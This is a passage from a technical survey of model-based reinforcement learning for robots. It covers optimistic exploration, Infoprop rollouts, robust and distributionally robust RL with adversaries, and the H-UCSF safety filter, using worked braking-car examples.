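$\lambda_n$ sets how much the agent values exploration. The agent is greedy when $\lambda_n$ is zero, and it ignores the task and only explores when $\lambda_n$ is very large. Sukhija and colleagues prove that, with a suitable $\lambda_n$, this score is an optimistic estimate of the true return. Their regret bound grows as $\Gamma_N^{3/2}\sqrt{N}$. It contains no constant raised to the power of the horizon, although the notation may hide other factors that depend on the length of an episode.

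The bonus rewards any uncertainty, even if it is irrelevant to the task. A car learning to brake could earn a bonus for finding out how it handles in reverse. H-UCRL explores an uncertainty only if resolving it favourably would increase the return.

But the simpler method has worked on hardware. With it, a radio-controlled car learned a fast parking manoeuvre in 20 trials, performing better than the best earlier method and needing fewer trials. Sukhija and colleagues believe this was the first demonstration of optimistic exploration with deep learned models in high-dimensional and real-world settings, five years after H-UCRL.

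*Sample-efficient and Scalable Exploration in Continuous-Time RL* (2025) checks more directly whether such a bonus changes which data the agent collects. On the cart-and-pole task, the agent with the bonus visited more uncertain states than PETS or an agent that planned with the mean model did, and its uncertainty still fell over time. However, this uncertainty was the model's own estimate, which can fall even when the predictions remain wrong.

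### How a policy exploits model errors

An agent can collect useful data and still learn the wrong behaviour from its model. In *Dyna-style* methods, the model generates simulated transitions, and a model-free algorithm uses them to train the policy. The policy can then learn to exploit the model's errors, a problem called model exploitation. For example, if a car's model wrongly predicts excellent braking on wet leaves, the policy may learn to steer towards them.

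This can happen even if the model is right on average. Suppose 100 policies would all earn 50 on the real system, and the model's estimates have independent, bell-shaped errors with a standard deviation of 10. The policy with the highest estimate will appear to earn about 75, because the agent has selected the largest overestimate.

Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024), in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, prove a limit on this overestimation for simulated runs that start from recorded states:

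$$J(\pi)\ge\hat J(\pi)-B,\qquad B=2r_{\max}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t(t+1)\,\Delta.$$

$\hat J$ is the return in the model, $J$ is the same policy's return under the real dynamics, and $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per step. Here $T$ is the last step of the simulated run. Δ is the model's worst error in the region where the agent uses it, measured as the largest difference between an event's probability in the model and its probability in the real system. A policy change that raises the return in the model by more than $B$ also improves the return on the real system.

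The bound $B$ grows quickly with the length of the run. Suppose the largest reward is 1, γ is close to 1, and the worst error is 0.01. Over 10 steps, the return is at most 10, and the model could overestimate it by up to 1.1. Over 100 steps, $B$ is about 101, which is more than the highest possible return of 100, so the bound is uninformative.

### Training only where the model is reliable

An earlier method, MBPO, kept its simulated runs short and lengthened them on a fixed schedule during training. Short runs limit the damage from model errors, but they can make the policy short-sighted. A fixed schedule also uses the same run length for every state, although a model may be accurate on dry asphalt and useless on ice.

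Frauenknecht and colleagues instead define a *certain region* that contains only the states and actions where the epistemic uncertainty $u$ is below a threshold κ:

$$\mathcal{E}=\{(s,a): u(s,a)<\kappa\}.$$

A simulated run stops when it leaves this region. The agent can't measure Δ because the true dynamics are unknown, so it relies on disagreement between the networks instead. The bound therefore guides the method's design but doesn't guarantee that the policy will work.

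MACURA bases the threshold on the uncertainty of the first simulated step from recorded states. It takes the value that 95% of these uncertainties fall below, averages it over training, and multiplies it by a factor the designer chooses. Simulated runs can last at most ten steps. On most of the simulated robots, MACURA learned substantially faster than MBPO, and its final policies were often better than those of SAC, the model-free algorithm that both methods use to train the policy.

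A lower factor limits the model more strictly, but it doesn't always make learning more reliable. On the simulated humanoid, a high factor let the policy exploit the model, as expected, but a very low one also made learning unstable. The researchers think the simulated data became so narrow that the agent's estimates of future reward overfitted to it.

### Longer simulated runs with Infoprop

Small errors can still add up within the certain region. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025), in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, address this with a method called Infoprop. At every step, it tries to keep the disagreement between networks from adding to the simulated noise:

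1. It combines the networks' predictions into a single mean $\bar\mu$ and noise variance $\bar\upsilon^2$, giving more weight to networks that predict less noise.
2. It measures how far the networks' means spread around the combined mean. This is the disagreement variance, $\upsilon_\Delta^2$.
3. It draws an outcome $\hat s$ from a randomly chosen network, as an ordinary simulation would.
4. It estimates what the real system would have done in that case. For a single state component, the estimate has the mean $\bar\mu+K(\hat s-\bar\mu)$ and variance $(1-K)\bar\upsilon^2$, where

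$$K=\frac{\bar\upsilon^2}{\bar\upsilon^2+\upsilon_\Delta^2}.$$

5. It draws the next state from this estimate and records how much information about the real system the step has lost.

If the networks agree perfectly, $K$ is 1 and the sample needs no correction. If they disagree strongly, $K$ is close to zero and the sample reveals almost nothing about the real outcome. The table applies this to the braking car, whose networks all predicted noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. (Infoprop divides the squared differences by five instead of four, so the disagreement is slightly smaller than in the earlier calculation.)

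| | Little data | More data |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement variance | 11.6 | 0.4 |
| $K$ | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Standard deviation of ordinary simulated outcomes | 3.4 m | 0.8 m |
| Standard deviation of Infoprop outcomes | 0.5 m | 0.5 m |
| Share of the noise variance left uncertain by the sample | 98% | 62% |

In both cases, the Infoprop outcomes are only as noisy as the real stops should be. But this doesn't make the car with little data safe to simulate, since its mean could be several metres wrong. Infoprop therefore ends a run if a single step loses more information than 99% of the steps in the recorded data would, or if the total loss reaches 100 times that of a very precise step. All the main experiments used these settings without further tuning.

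Infoprop assumes that, within the certain region, the combined mean has no systematic error and the networks don't underestimate the noise. The walking-robot model that Singh audited would badly violate the second assumption, although its designers trained its noise estimates differently. Errors that all the networks share would violate the first assumption without triggering either stopping rule.

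On a simulated one-legged hopper, Infoprop's runs stayed close to the real behaviour for up to 100 steps, compared with about ten for MBPO and MACURA. Across several simulated robots, the full algorithm, Infoprop-Dyna, learned at least as well as MACURA and outperformed SAC with a fraction of the real interactions. But it was unstable on the humanoid, which MACURA had handled well. Frauenknecht and colleagues again suspect overfitting, so more accurate simulated data don't necessarily produce a better policy.

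### Racing the Mini Wheelbot

Subhasish, Hose and Trimpe (2026) tested Infoprop-Dyna on a real robot in *Learning to Race in Minutes*. The robot, described in *The Mini Wheelbot* (2025), is a small unicycle that balances with a reaction wheel and can reset itself after a failed trial. It cannot steer directly, so it turns through gyroscopic effects and the contact between its wheel and the ground, both of which are hard to simulate accurately.

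The agent had to drive around a fixed track as fast as possible. It observed the robot's estimated state and the next 30 points of the track, and controlled the motor torques directly. The reward favoured speed and penalised crashing or straying from the centre line. Because the robot could only estimate its own state, the researchers gave the model a short history of past estimates and actions.

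Training started with one minute of data from a person driving the robot with a joystick. The agent then alternated between driving on the track and training in its learned model on a computing cluster, with no engineered simulator. It completed its first lap after six minutes of real experience and reached its best performance after 11 minutes.

| | Joystick-driven controller | Learned policy after 11 minutes |
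|---|---|---|
| Average speed | 0.15 m/s | 0.50 m/s |
| Top speed | 0.33 m/s | 0.97 m/s |

The learned policy also completed more than three times as many laps and stayed closer to the centre line. It had learned to slip through fast corners in a controlled way, a behaviour that would be hard to reproduce in a physics simulator.

Frauenknecht and colleagues describe this as substantially outperforming nonlinear model-predictive control, a method that repeatedly plans a few steps ahead with a model of the machine. But the comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the baseline was a neural network that imitated such a controller and followed a person's steering commands. Nobody had designed a controller for racing this robot, so one built for racing might have been much faster.

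The result shows that a difficult robot can learn from very little real data. It's unclear how much of the saving came from handling uncertainty, because Subhasish and colleagues report a single training run and no version of the agent without Infoprop. Model-free agents have also learned quickly on hardware, including a robot that learned to walk in 20 minutes. The 11 minutes don't include the experience used to build the earlier controller, which provided the first minute of data.

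### Seeking uncertainty and avoiding it

H-UCRL leads the agent towards uncertain states, while Infoprop keeps its simulated runs away from them. These aims are compatible because H-UCRL guides where the agent collects real data, and Infoprop limits where it trusts simulated data. For example, a car that brakes on ice for the first time gets real measurements from an unfamiliar situation, but if it practises on ice in a model trained only on data from asphalt, it learns from predictions that no measurements support.

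Exploration also expands the region in which the agent can train. In MACURA and Infoprop-Dyna, the agent explores by adding random noise to its actions, with each noise value partly related to the last so that the agent doesn't just jitter. On the humanoid, MACURA performed much worse without this noise because the region where its model was certain didn't expand effectively. Frauenknecht and colleagues warn that subtracting uncertainty from the reward, as some methods do, can discourage the agent from visiting the states it needs to learn about.

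Even so, the two methods are hard to combine. In its first episodes, H-UCRL planned a swing to the top of the pendulum's arc, where it had no data. A rule that stopped every simulated run at the edge of the region where the model was certain would have cut this plan short, and the agent might never have tried it. One solution would be to train two policies, an optimistic one to collect data and a more cautious one to do the job. But the optimistic policy would still have to run on the real machine, where its failed attempts could do damage.

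## How can a policy keep working when its model is wrong or conditions change?

A policy can fail on a real system because its model was wrong or because the system changed. More data can correct the model but can't prevent later changes to the system, such as a car carrying a heavier load. Researchers use "robustness" to mean coping with either problem, although the remedies differ.

In the braking example, the upper limit on stopping distance for the car with more data was 44.4 m, just short of an obstacle 45 m ahead. If a full load adds 3 m, the limit rises to 47.4 m and the late stop fails the check again, even though the networks' predictions now almost match. More test stops won't solve this, because the loaded car needs 45 m on average and noise would carry it into the obstacle about half the time. The car has to brake earlier, either always or only when it measures a full load.

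A weight sensor makes the load part of the state, so the model can learn the load's effect. But some variation always remains unmeasured, such as ice around the next bend, which no car has a sensor for.

### Planning for a set of dynamics

A *robust Markov decision process* (robust MDP) replaces the single description of the dynamics with a set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible ones. The agent looks for the policy with the best return under the least favourable member of the set:

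$$\max_\pi\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{P}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\right].$$

The set usually surrounds a *nominal* model $P^0$, which describes normal conditions, and the designer chooses how far it extends. In the most common version, the worst case can be different for every state and action. The agent can then calculate the value of an action one step at a time:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\left[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right].$$

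Apart from the minimum over $P$, this is the standard equation of reinforcement learning.

The designer also has to choose how to measure the distance from the nominal model. Jiao and Li (2025), in *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use *total variation*, which lets an adversary shift up to a share σ of the probability from some outcomes to others. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, use the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

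$$\sum_{s'}P(s')\log\frac{P(s')}{P^0(s')}\le\delta.$$

This sum is infinite if $P$ gives any probability to an outcome that is impossible under $P^0$. A KL set can therefore include models where a rare accident is more common, but not models where an accident that is impossible under $P^0$ can happen.

The choice can reverse a decision. Suppose a successful late stop is worth 10, an early stop 9 and a collision 0. Under normal conditions, a late stop ends in a collision 5% of the time and an early stop never does.

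| Dynamics considered | Late stop | Early stop | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal only | 9.5 | 9.0 | Late |
| KL set, δ = 0.07 | 8.5 | 9.0 | Early |
| Total variation set, σ = 0.1 | 8.5 | 8.1 | Late |

Both sets allow the late stop to fail about 15% of the time. But the total variation set also allows the early stop to fail 10% of the time, so braking early no longer looks worthwhile. A policy can therefore be robust to errors that have little to do with the dangers on a particular road.

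### Three kinds of adversary

Researchers often treat the minimum over dynamics as a game. The agent commits to a policy, and an imagined adversary then picks the disturbance that hurts that policy most. Control engineers have long used the same idea under the name H-infinity control. Curi, Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the dynamics as

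$$s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t,\bar a_t)+\omega_t,$$

where $\bar a_t$ is the adversary's action. They distinguish three versions of the game:

- In the *adversarial-robust* version, the adversary has its own actions and can respond to the state at every step. It might make the road icy just as the car starts to brake.
- In the *action-robust* version, the two share control of the same action. If the agent applies full braking and the adversary, with a 30% share, applies none, the car brakes at 70%. This can represent worn tyres or tyres at the wrong pressure.
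- In the *parameter-robust* version, the adversary sets a physical quantity such as the car's mass and can't react to what happens afterwards. The full load in the braking example is a disturbance of this kind.

The adversarial-robust version is the most general and the most demanding. Unlike a fixed load, an adversary can react to the car and apply its most harmful disturbance when the car is most vulnerable.

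### How RH-UCRL works

Finding a robust policy is hard even with known dynamics. When the agent also has to learn the dynamics, it doesn't know which disturbance would be worst. Curi and his co-authors propose RH-UCRL (the extra R stands for "robust"), an algorithm that adds an adversary to the optimistic exploration method H-UCRL.

The model predicts the next state from the current state and both players' actions, and an imagined controller η can move each prediction anywhere within the plausible range. For an agent's policy π and an adversary's policy $\bar\pi$, this gives two estimates of the return:

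$$J^{(o)}(\pi,\bar\pi)=\max_{\eta}J(\pi,\bar\pi,\eta),\qquad J^{(p)}(\pi,\bar\pi)=\min_{\eta}J(\pi,\bar\pi,\eta).$$

If the plausible set contains the true dynamics, the true return lies between the optimistic estimate $J^{(o)}$ and the pessimistic estimate $J^{(p)}$. Each episode $t$ then has four steps:

1. The agent chooses the policy that does best against its worst adversary, according to the optimistic estimate: $\pi_t\in\arg\max_\pi\min_{\bar\pi}J^{(o)}(\pi,\bar\pi)$.
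2. The adversary chooses the policy that does most harm to $\pi_t$, according to the pessimistic estimate: $\bar\pi_t\in\arg\min_{\bar\pi}J^{(p)}(\pi_t,\bar\pi)$.
3. Both policies run on the real system.
4. The agent adds the recorded transitions to its data and updates the model.

After the last episode, the algorithm returns the policy from the episode with the highest pessimistic estimate $J^{(p)}(\pi_t,\bar\pi_t)$. This needs no extra computation, since step 2 has already produced the estimates. The final policy is therefore one that the agent has tried, and often not the most recent.

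In the braking example, the adversary could control how heavily the car is loaded. With little data, the plausible mean stopping distances run from 34.4 to 49.6 m, and a full load adds 3 m. The agent tries braking late because a fully loaded car might stop in only 37.4 m, while the adversary chooses a full load because the stop might take 52.6 m. The trial therefore provides data on late braking with a full load, the case that determines whether late braking is robust. As the range narrows around 45 m, even the optimistic estimate no longer supports braking late, so the agent starts to brake earlier.

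The agent explores policies that might be robust, while the adversary explores disturbances that might be harmful. If the adversary has only one possible policy, RH-UCRL becomes H-UCRL.

Step 3 is demanding in practice because someone has to produce the disturbances on the real system during training and record them. Curi and colleagues give the example of changing the surface on which the car brakes. A test centre can load a car or wet a track, but it can't easily produce every combination of wear, weather and load. RH-UCRL also deliberately combines an untested policy with the disturbance most likely to make it fail, which helps it learn about collisions but also makes them more likely during training.

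### What the guarantee covers

The proof compares the two estimates. With high probability, the robust regret of an episode, meaning the gap in worst-case return between the best robust policy and the agent's policy, is at most

$$J^{(o)}(\pi_t,\bar\pi_t)-J^{(p)}(\pi_t,\bar\pi_t).$$

The best robust policy can't do better than the agent's optimistic estimate, because otherwise the agent would have chosen that policy. The agent's own policy can't do worse than the pessimistic estimate, because the adversary has already looked for the worst case. As with H-UCRL, a wide gap between the two estimates means that the episode passed through uncertain states and so provided data about them.

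The total regret bound has the same form as H-UCRL's. It grows exponentially with the length of an episode, so it can't predict how many trials a robot needs either, but for Gaussian processes with common kernels the average regret per episode again falls towards zero. The proof also requires several conditions:

- The dynamics, the policies and the model's uncertainty change smoothly from state to state.
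- The agent knows the reward function and observes the full state.
- The system returns to a known starting state after every episode.
- The true dynamics stay inside the plausible set everywhere and throughout training.
- The algorithm solves the games in steps 1 and 2 exactly.

The experiments with neural networks don't meet all of these conditions. Training found only approximate solutions to the games, and the plausible set extended just one standard deviation from the mean prediction (β = 1). If the errors followed a bell curve, the true value would fall outside this range for about a third of single predictions. The researchers recalibrated their ensembles after every episode, but that doesn't ensure that the set contains the truth everywhere.

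The guarantee also covers only disturbances that the adversary could have chosen. If the adversary can change only the car's load, the guarantee does not cover driving on ice.

### RH-UCRL in simulation

The researchers first tested RH-UCRL on a pendulum that starts hanging down and has to swing up. They compared it with H-UCRL, which was trained without disturbances, and with a specialised robust method for each version of the game. RH-UCRL and H-UCRL both learned to swing the pendulum up, while the specialised methods never did, because their random exploration was not enough. As the disturbances grew stronger, H-UCRL's return fell further than RH-UCRL's.

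The larger tests used six simulated systems: Half Cheetah, Hopper, Inverted Pendulum, Reacher, Swimmer and Walker. RH-UCRL trained for 200 episodes. Two of the specialised methods, RARL and RAP, trained for 1,000 because they learn less from each one. RARL trains against an adversary that pushes the robot, and RAP trains against a population of such adversaries. The researchers measured worst-case return in the first two versions of the game by freezing each finished policy and training a new adversary against it for 200 episodes.

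| Version | What the adversary controls | Specialised methods | Result for RH-UCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial-robust | Forces on parts of the robot | RARL, RAP | Best worst-case return overall; no method had the best average return on every task |
| Action-robust | A 30% share of every action | AR-DDPG | Mostly the best worst-case return; average return level with or above AR-DDPG's |
| Parameter-robust | The robot's mass, from 0.001 to 2 times normal (0.5 to 1.5 for Swimmer) | Domain randomisation, EPOpt | Nearly constant return as the mass changed, except on Walker |

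In these tests, the Inverted Pendulum starts near the top and only has to stay up. RH-UCRL was the only method to find a policy that was robust to forces on the pole. RAP kept the pendulum up against its own adversaries during training but failed against a newly trained one. A policy that withstands the disturbances in its training may therefore not be robust, even if those disturbances were meant to be hostile.

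Further experiments tested three simplified versions of RH-UCRL to see which parts mattered. In the first, the adversary used the average prediction instead of the pessimistic one. In the parameter-robust test on the Inverted Pendulum, this adversary soon settled on a small mass and never tried another, so the agent learned to handle only that mass. The other two versions removed exploration by both players, and one of these also removed the learned model. All three were less robust than RH-UCRL against separate adversaries. They did better in the action-robust tests, possibly because an adversary that shares the agent's controls also makes it explore. On Hopper with varying mass, the version without a learned model beat the equivalent version with one, perhaps because episodes there end early and 200 of them provided too little data to fit the model.

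These results support the claim that planning with epistemic uncertainty helps an agent become robust with little data. They don't show that RARL or RAP would remain worse with unlimited training, since 1,000 episodes is few for such methods. The measured worst case is the worst that one newly trained adversary found, and a stronger adversary might have found something worse. Each result is an average over five runs, all in simulation, where disturbances are easy and safe to add.

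*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether robustness to one kind of disturbance carries over to others. It evaluated 17 robust algorithms, including RARL and domain randomisation but not RH-UCRL, under 273 combinations of disturbances to sensors, actions, dynamics, rewards and timing. The robust methods did better than standard ones on average, but both groups got much worse as the disturbances grew. The kind of disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did well. An engineer who expects friction to change therefore can't safely choose an algorithm just because it was designed for such changes, and has to test it under them.

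### Are worst-case policies too cautious?

A common objection to worst-case planning is that it treats the environment as an adversary, when a road doesn't become icier because a car is about to brake late. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) calls worst-case analysis overly pessimistic for this reason. The pessimism grows when the adversary can choose conditions separately for every state and action, because the policy must then prepare for several rare misfortunes in a row.

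Wang and colleagues proved that a large enough KL set makes the agent plan for the worst path that could occur. This happens once δ reaches $\ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is the smallest non-zero probability in the nominal model, because the adversary can then make any possible outcome certain. In the example with a 5% risk of collision, the threshold is δ = ln 20, or about 3. At or above this value, the agent treats every late stop as a collision, so the probabilities in the model no longer affect its decision.

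The effect of caution on performance varies across experiments. In most of RH-UCRL's adversarial-robust tasks, worst-case training gave an average return at least as good as H-UCRL's, perhaps because the adversary pushed the agent into states it would not otherwise have explored. In *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested robust policies on a small artificial problem. All of them beat the ordinary policy once a measure of the disturbance exceeded 0.6, but under milder disturbances at least some had no advantage.

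One remedy is to use data to choose a smaller set. Suppose records from a fleet show that the load adds no more than 0.5 m on 95% of trips. A car that prepares only for those trips has a limit of 44.9 m, so it can brake late. Some methods similarly plan for a chosen quantile of the possible dynamics. But the fleet's owner must accept the risk on the other 5% of trips, and conditions next winter may differ from those in last year's records.

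A *soft-robust* objective removes the hard boundary. The adversary can choose any dynamics, but the further they are from the nominal model, the more the calculation adds back to the agent's return:

$$\max_\pi\min_P\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{P}\left[\sum_t r_t+\beta\,D(P_t,P^0_t)\right].$$

$D$ measures the distance at each step, and β here sets the penalty on that distance, not the width of the plausible set. The agent considers only small changes when the penalty is high and prepares for large ones when it is low. In He and colleagues' experiment, policies with soft and hard limits performed similarly, and several of the soft versions were faster to compute. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead proposes a method that improves the ordinary return at each update without letting the worst-case return fall. This avoids giving up everyday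 performance for a slightly better worst case, although the designer still has to define the worst case.

The agent can also adapt while it operates. A car could estimate its load during a few gentle stops, then brake early only on trips when it is full. This requires a policy with memory, whereas RH-UCRL's policy depends only on the current state.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the advantage of adapting with a choice between two slot machines. The first pays out half the time, and the agent's recorded data contain nothing about the second. An agent with a large enough penalty for uncertainty always plays the first machine, even if the second is much better. A policy with memory, trained instead to maximise its average return over many plausible models, briefly tries the second machine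 and then commits to whichever is better.

For example, suppose ten tries out of 100 are enough to tell which machine is better. If the second machine pays out 90% of the time, the adaptive agent wins about 90 times, 40 more than the cautious agent's 50. If the second machine pays out only 10% of the time, the adaptive agent wins about 46 times, losing only about four wins by exploring.

Ni and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm, NEUBAY, which trains on simulated runs of several hundred steps and stops them when the model becomes too uncertain. Across 33 recorded datasets, NEUBAY performed about as well as the leading cautious methods and set new best scores on seven. Its advantage was clearest where the recorded behaviour was poor, since there was more to gain from trying something else.

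Adaptation works best when the agent can gather evidence harmlessly before it has to act on it. Trying a bad slot machine loses one coin, but a wrong guess about ice on the road can wreck a car. Caution about the model's errors is also easier to give up than caution about real variation, because an agent can correct a wrong estimate by testing it but can't find out today whether the road will freeze tonight.

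### Learning from normal conditions alone

RH-UCRL trains with disturbances present. In *distributionally robust reinforcement learning*, the agent usually collects data only under nominal conditions but has to prepare for every other condition in a set the designer has chosen. Recent theoretical work shows that the amount of nominal data this takes depends heavily on how the agent is allowed to collect it.

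The most generous assumption is a *generative model*, a simulator that the agent can start in any state with any action, as often as it likes. Wang and colleagues assume this for KL sets. When δ is very small, their method needs about as much data as ordinary reinforcement learning. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

samples for $S$ states, $A$ actions and an error of at most ε. When δ is so large that the agent plans for the worst path, the number becomes $SA/p$, which doesn't depend on ε at all. The agent only has to find out which outcomes are possible, not how likely they are. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and $p$ = 0.05, these formulas give 100,000 and 20 samples for each state and action. Extreme caution is therefore cheap to learn, even if it is expensive to live with. At δ = 0.07, the value in the braking example, the bound is about eight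 times the ordinary one.

A car can't start from any state it likes. Jiao and Li, in a version of their paper revised in October 2026, assume only one continuous recording of a fixed policy acting under nominal conditions. Their algorithm is a form of *Q-learning*, which updates its estimate of an action's value directly from each recorded transition. The difficulty is that the recorded outcomes are normal ones, while the update needs worst-case ones. The algorithm therefore alters the data:

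1. It records the next state and looks up that state's estimated value.
2. It estimates, from earlier transitions, a threshold that separates the best share σ of outcomes from the rest.
3. If the outcome belongs to that best share, the algorithm replaces it with the worst state it knows. Otherwise it keeps the outcome.
4. It updates the value of the action as usual.

With σ = 0.1, for example, the algorithm would treat ten of every 100 late stops as collisions even though the car stopped in time. The algorithm doesn't have to store a model of the dynamics, so for 10,000 states and ten actions it keeps a few hundred thousand numbers instead of the billion in a full table of transition probabilities.

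Jiao and Li proved that the number of steps this takes is at most about

$$\frac{1}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)}\left(t_{\text{mix}}+\frac{1}{m\,(1-\gamma)^2\,\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

Here $m$ is the larger of σ and 1 − γ, $\mu_{\min}$ is the share of time the recorded policy spends on its least-visited state-action pair, and $t_{\text{mix}}$ is the time until the system's state depends little on where it started. When σ is larger than 1 − γ, the bound is lower than the corresponding bound for ordinary Q-learning, probably because an adversary that can ruin any step makes the distant future matter less.

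The recorded policy must keep visiting every state and every action, including dangerous ones. If it spends a thousandth of its time on the rarest of these, and γ = 0.9, σ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is a billion steps even when $t_{\text{mix}}$ is negligible. At ten steps per second, that is about three years. This is only a rough estimate because the formula leaves out constants, but it suggests that collecting the data on a single machine may be impractical.

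He et al. let the agent choose its own actions, but only under nominal conditions. They show that difficulty depends on $C_{vr}$, the largest ratio, over all policies and states, of how often a policy visits a state under the worst-case dynamics to how often it visits that state in training. If a car skids in one of every million stops in training but in one of every ten on winter roads, the worst case, $C_{vr}$ is at least 100,000. In their bounds, the number of episodes needed grows in proportion to $C_{vr}$. They also constructed problems in which $C_{vr}$ grows exponentially with the number of actions, and so does the regret of any algorithm.

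Earlier work avoided this problem by assuming that the worst case always leads to a *fail-state*, such as a crash, where the agent earns nothing whatever it does and so needs no data on how to act. The assumption doesn't fit a skidding car, because the agent can still affect the outcome but may have almost no experience of skidding.

The table compares the data access that each guarantee assumes. *ORVIT* (2025) and *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) also study learning by interaction. The first covers uncertainty sets based on the KL and chi-squared divergences, and the second extends the theory beyond tabular problems, which treat each state separately.

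| Work | Access to data | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Curi and colleagues | Episodes on the real system, with the disturbances included | Someone has to produce the disturbances |
| Wang and colleagues | A simulator that can start from any state and action | Real machines rarely allow this |
| Jiao and Li | One long recording under nominal conditions | The recorded policy must visit every state and action |
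| He and colleagues | Episodes under nominal conditions, with the agent choosing its actions | States that matter after a change must not be too rare in training |
| *ORVIT* | Episodes under nominal conditions, with the agent choosing its actions | The agent never experiences the changed dynamics |
| *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* | Episodes under nominal conditions, with the agent choosing its actions | The agent never experiences the changed dynamics |

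The result from He et al. helps explain why RH-UCRL brings the adversary into training. If skids are rare on dry roads, a car can learn about them far sooner on a wet test track than by waiting for one to happen, but the track has to be somewhere a skid does no harm.

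## Can an agent avoid failures while it is still learning?

An agent can largely avoid failures while learning if it starts with some behaviour that is already safe and has a reasonable estimate of where its model is wrong. One recent method cut failures in simulation about a hundredfold, and others let a real remote-controlled race car learn without exceeding its safety budget. But most of the guarantees are weaker than the word "safe" suggests, and all of them depend on the agent's uncertainty estimate.

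### Three meanings of "safe"

The most common definition comes from the *constrained Markov decision process* (constrained MDP). Every step has a cost as well as a reward, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest return whose expected total cost stays within a budget $d$:

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi)\quad\text{such that}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\right]\le d.$$

The total cost has the same form as a return, so ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can handle it with little change. A separate limit on the total cost also stops the agent from making up for violations by earning more reward.

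However, the budget limits only the average cost. Suppose a car practises stopping in front of a foam block, the cost is the speed at which it hits the foam, and the budget is 1 km/h per stop. One policy hits the block at 1 km/h every time. Another has a 2% chance of hitting it at 50 km/h on each stop and otherwise stops cleanly. Both have an expected cost of 1 km/h, so both count as safe, but the second has an 87% chance of at least one 50 km/h collision in 100 stops. Discounting can also hide failures that happen late. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 adds less than 1% as much to the total cost as the same collision at the start.

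A stricter definition limits the probability that anything goes wrong during a run. Curi, Lederer and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters*, call a policy *K-step δ-safe* if

$$P(s_k\text{ is safe for all }k=0,\dots,K)\ge 1-\delta.$$

This is much stronger than limiting the chance of failure at each step separately. A policy with a 0.1% chance of failing at each step has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 steps. K has to be finite because unbounded noise may eventually push the system out of any bounded safe region, whatever the policy does. The definition covers only one episode, so with δ = 0.01 an agent could still have a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 episodes.

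Neither definition specifies which dynamics the agent should use in the calculation. The strictest requirement is that the constraint must hold under every plausible model. In the earlier braking example with little data, braking late has an average collision risk of 20% across the five networks. If the car's owner accepts a 25% risk, an agent that averages over the networks can brake late. An agent that must meet the limit under every plausible model has to brake earlier, because one of the networks predicts a collision.

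Several recent methods combine this requirement with a limit on expected cost. H-UCSF, Curi's safety algorithm, combines it with a stricter limit, on the probability of failure in a run.

### How H-UCSF checks each action

H-UCSF stands for Hallucinating Upper Confidence Safety Filter. A *safety filter* checks each action a policy proposes and replaces any it can't verify as safe. The policy can come from any reinforcement learning algorithm and may ignore the constraints.

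An action can be harmless now and still make a crash unavoidable later, so the filter has to account for the long-term consequences. Curi and colleagues do this by turning the constraint into a cost. In the simplest version, the cost $c$ is 1 in every unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. They then train a *backup policy* that ignores the task and only tries to keep this cost low, while the imagined controller η tries to raise it. This is a robust game like the one in RH-UCRL, and it also produces a pessimistic estimate of the cost from each state:

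$$V(s)=\max_{\eta}\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k\gamma^k c(s_k)\,\middle|\,s_0=s\right].$$

$V(s)$ is the expected cost of switching to the backup policy in state $s$, under the least favourable plausible model. If a state is already unsafe, its $V$ is at least 1, so every state with a $V$ below 1 is safe. The filter uses a stricter limit ξ to leave room for noise, and the states with $V(s)\le\xi$ form the *certified set*. Designers can also use costs that depend on how close a state is to danger, which makes learning easier. But if these costs can be negative, later negative costs can cancel out a violation, so the limit has to be lower.

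All of this training happens in the model. On the real system, the filter repeats the same steps at every moment:

1. If the current state is outside the certified set, the backup policy takes over.
2. Otherwise, the ordinary policy proposes an action.
3. The filter looks for the action closest to the proposed one that keeps the expected $V$ of the next state at or below ξ, even for the least favourable prediction in the plausible range. A proposed action that already meets this condition goes through unchanged.
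4. The system carries out the action.

For example, suppose a car covers 2 m between decisions and its backup policy is to brake. With little data, the upper limit on its stopping distance is 50.6 m. The filter lets the car keep its speed if it is at least 52.6 m from an obstacle, because it could still stop in time after another 2 m. If the car is any closer, the filter makes it brake. With more data, the upper limit falls to 44.4 m, so the car can keep its speed as long as it is at least 46.4 m away.

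The filter optimises only one action at a time because $V$ accounts for what happens afterwards. Similar filters plan a whole sequence of actions at every step, which takes more computation. Curi and colleagues' one-step search still used 1,000 candidate actions in each of five rounds.

### What H-UCSF guarantees

Curi and colleagues prove that the filtered policy is K-step δ-safe from any state in the certified set. The restriction to this set is necessary because a failure can become unavoidable before it happens. For example, if a car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a wall one metre away, no filter can prevent the crash.

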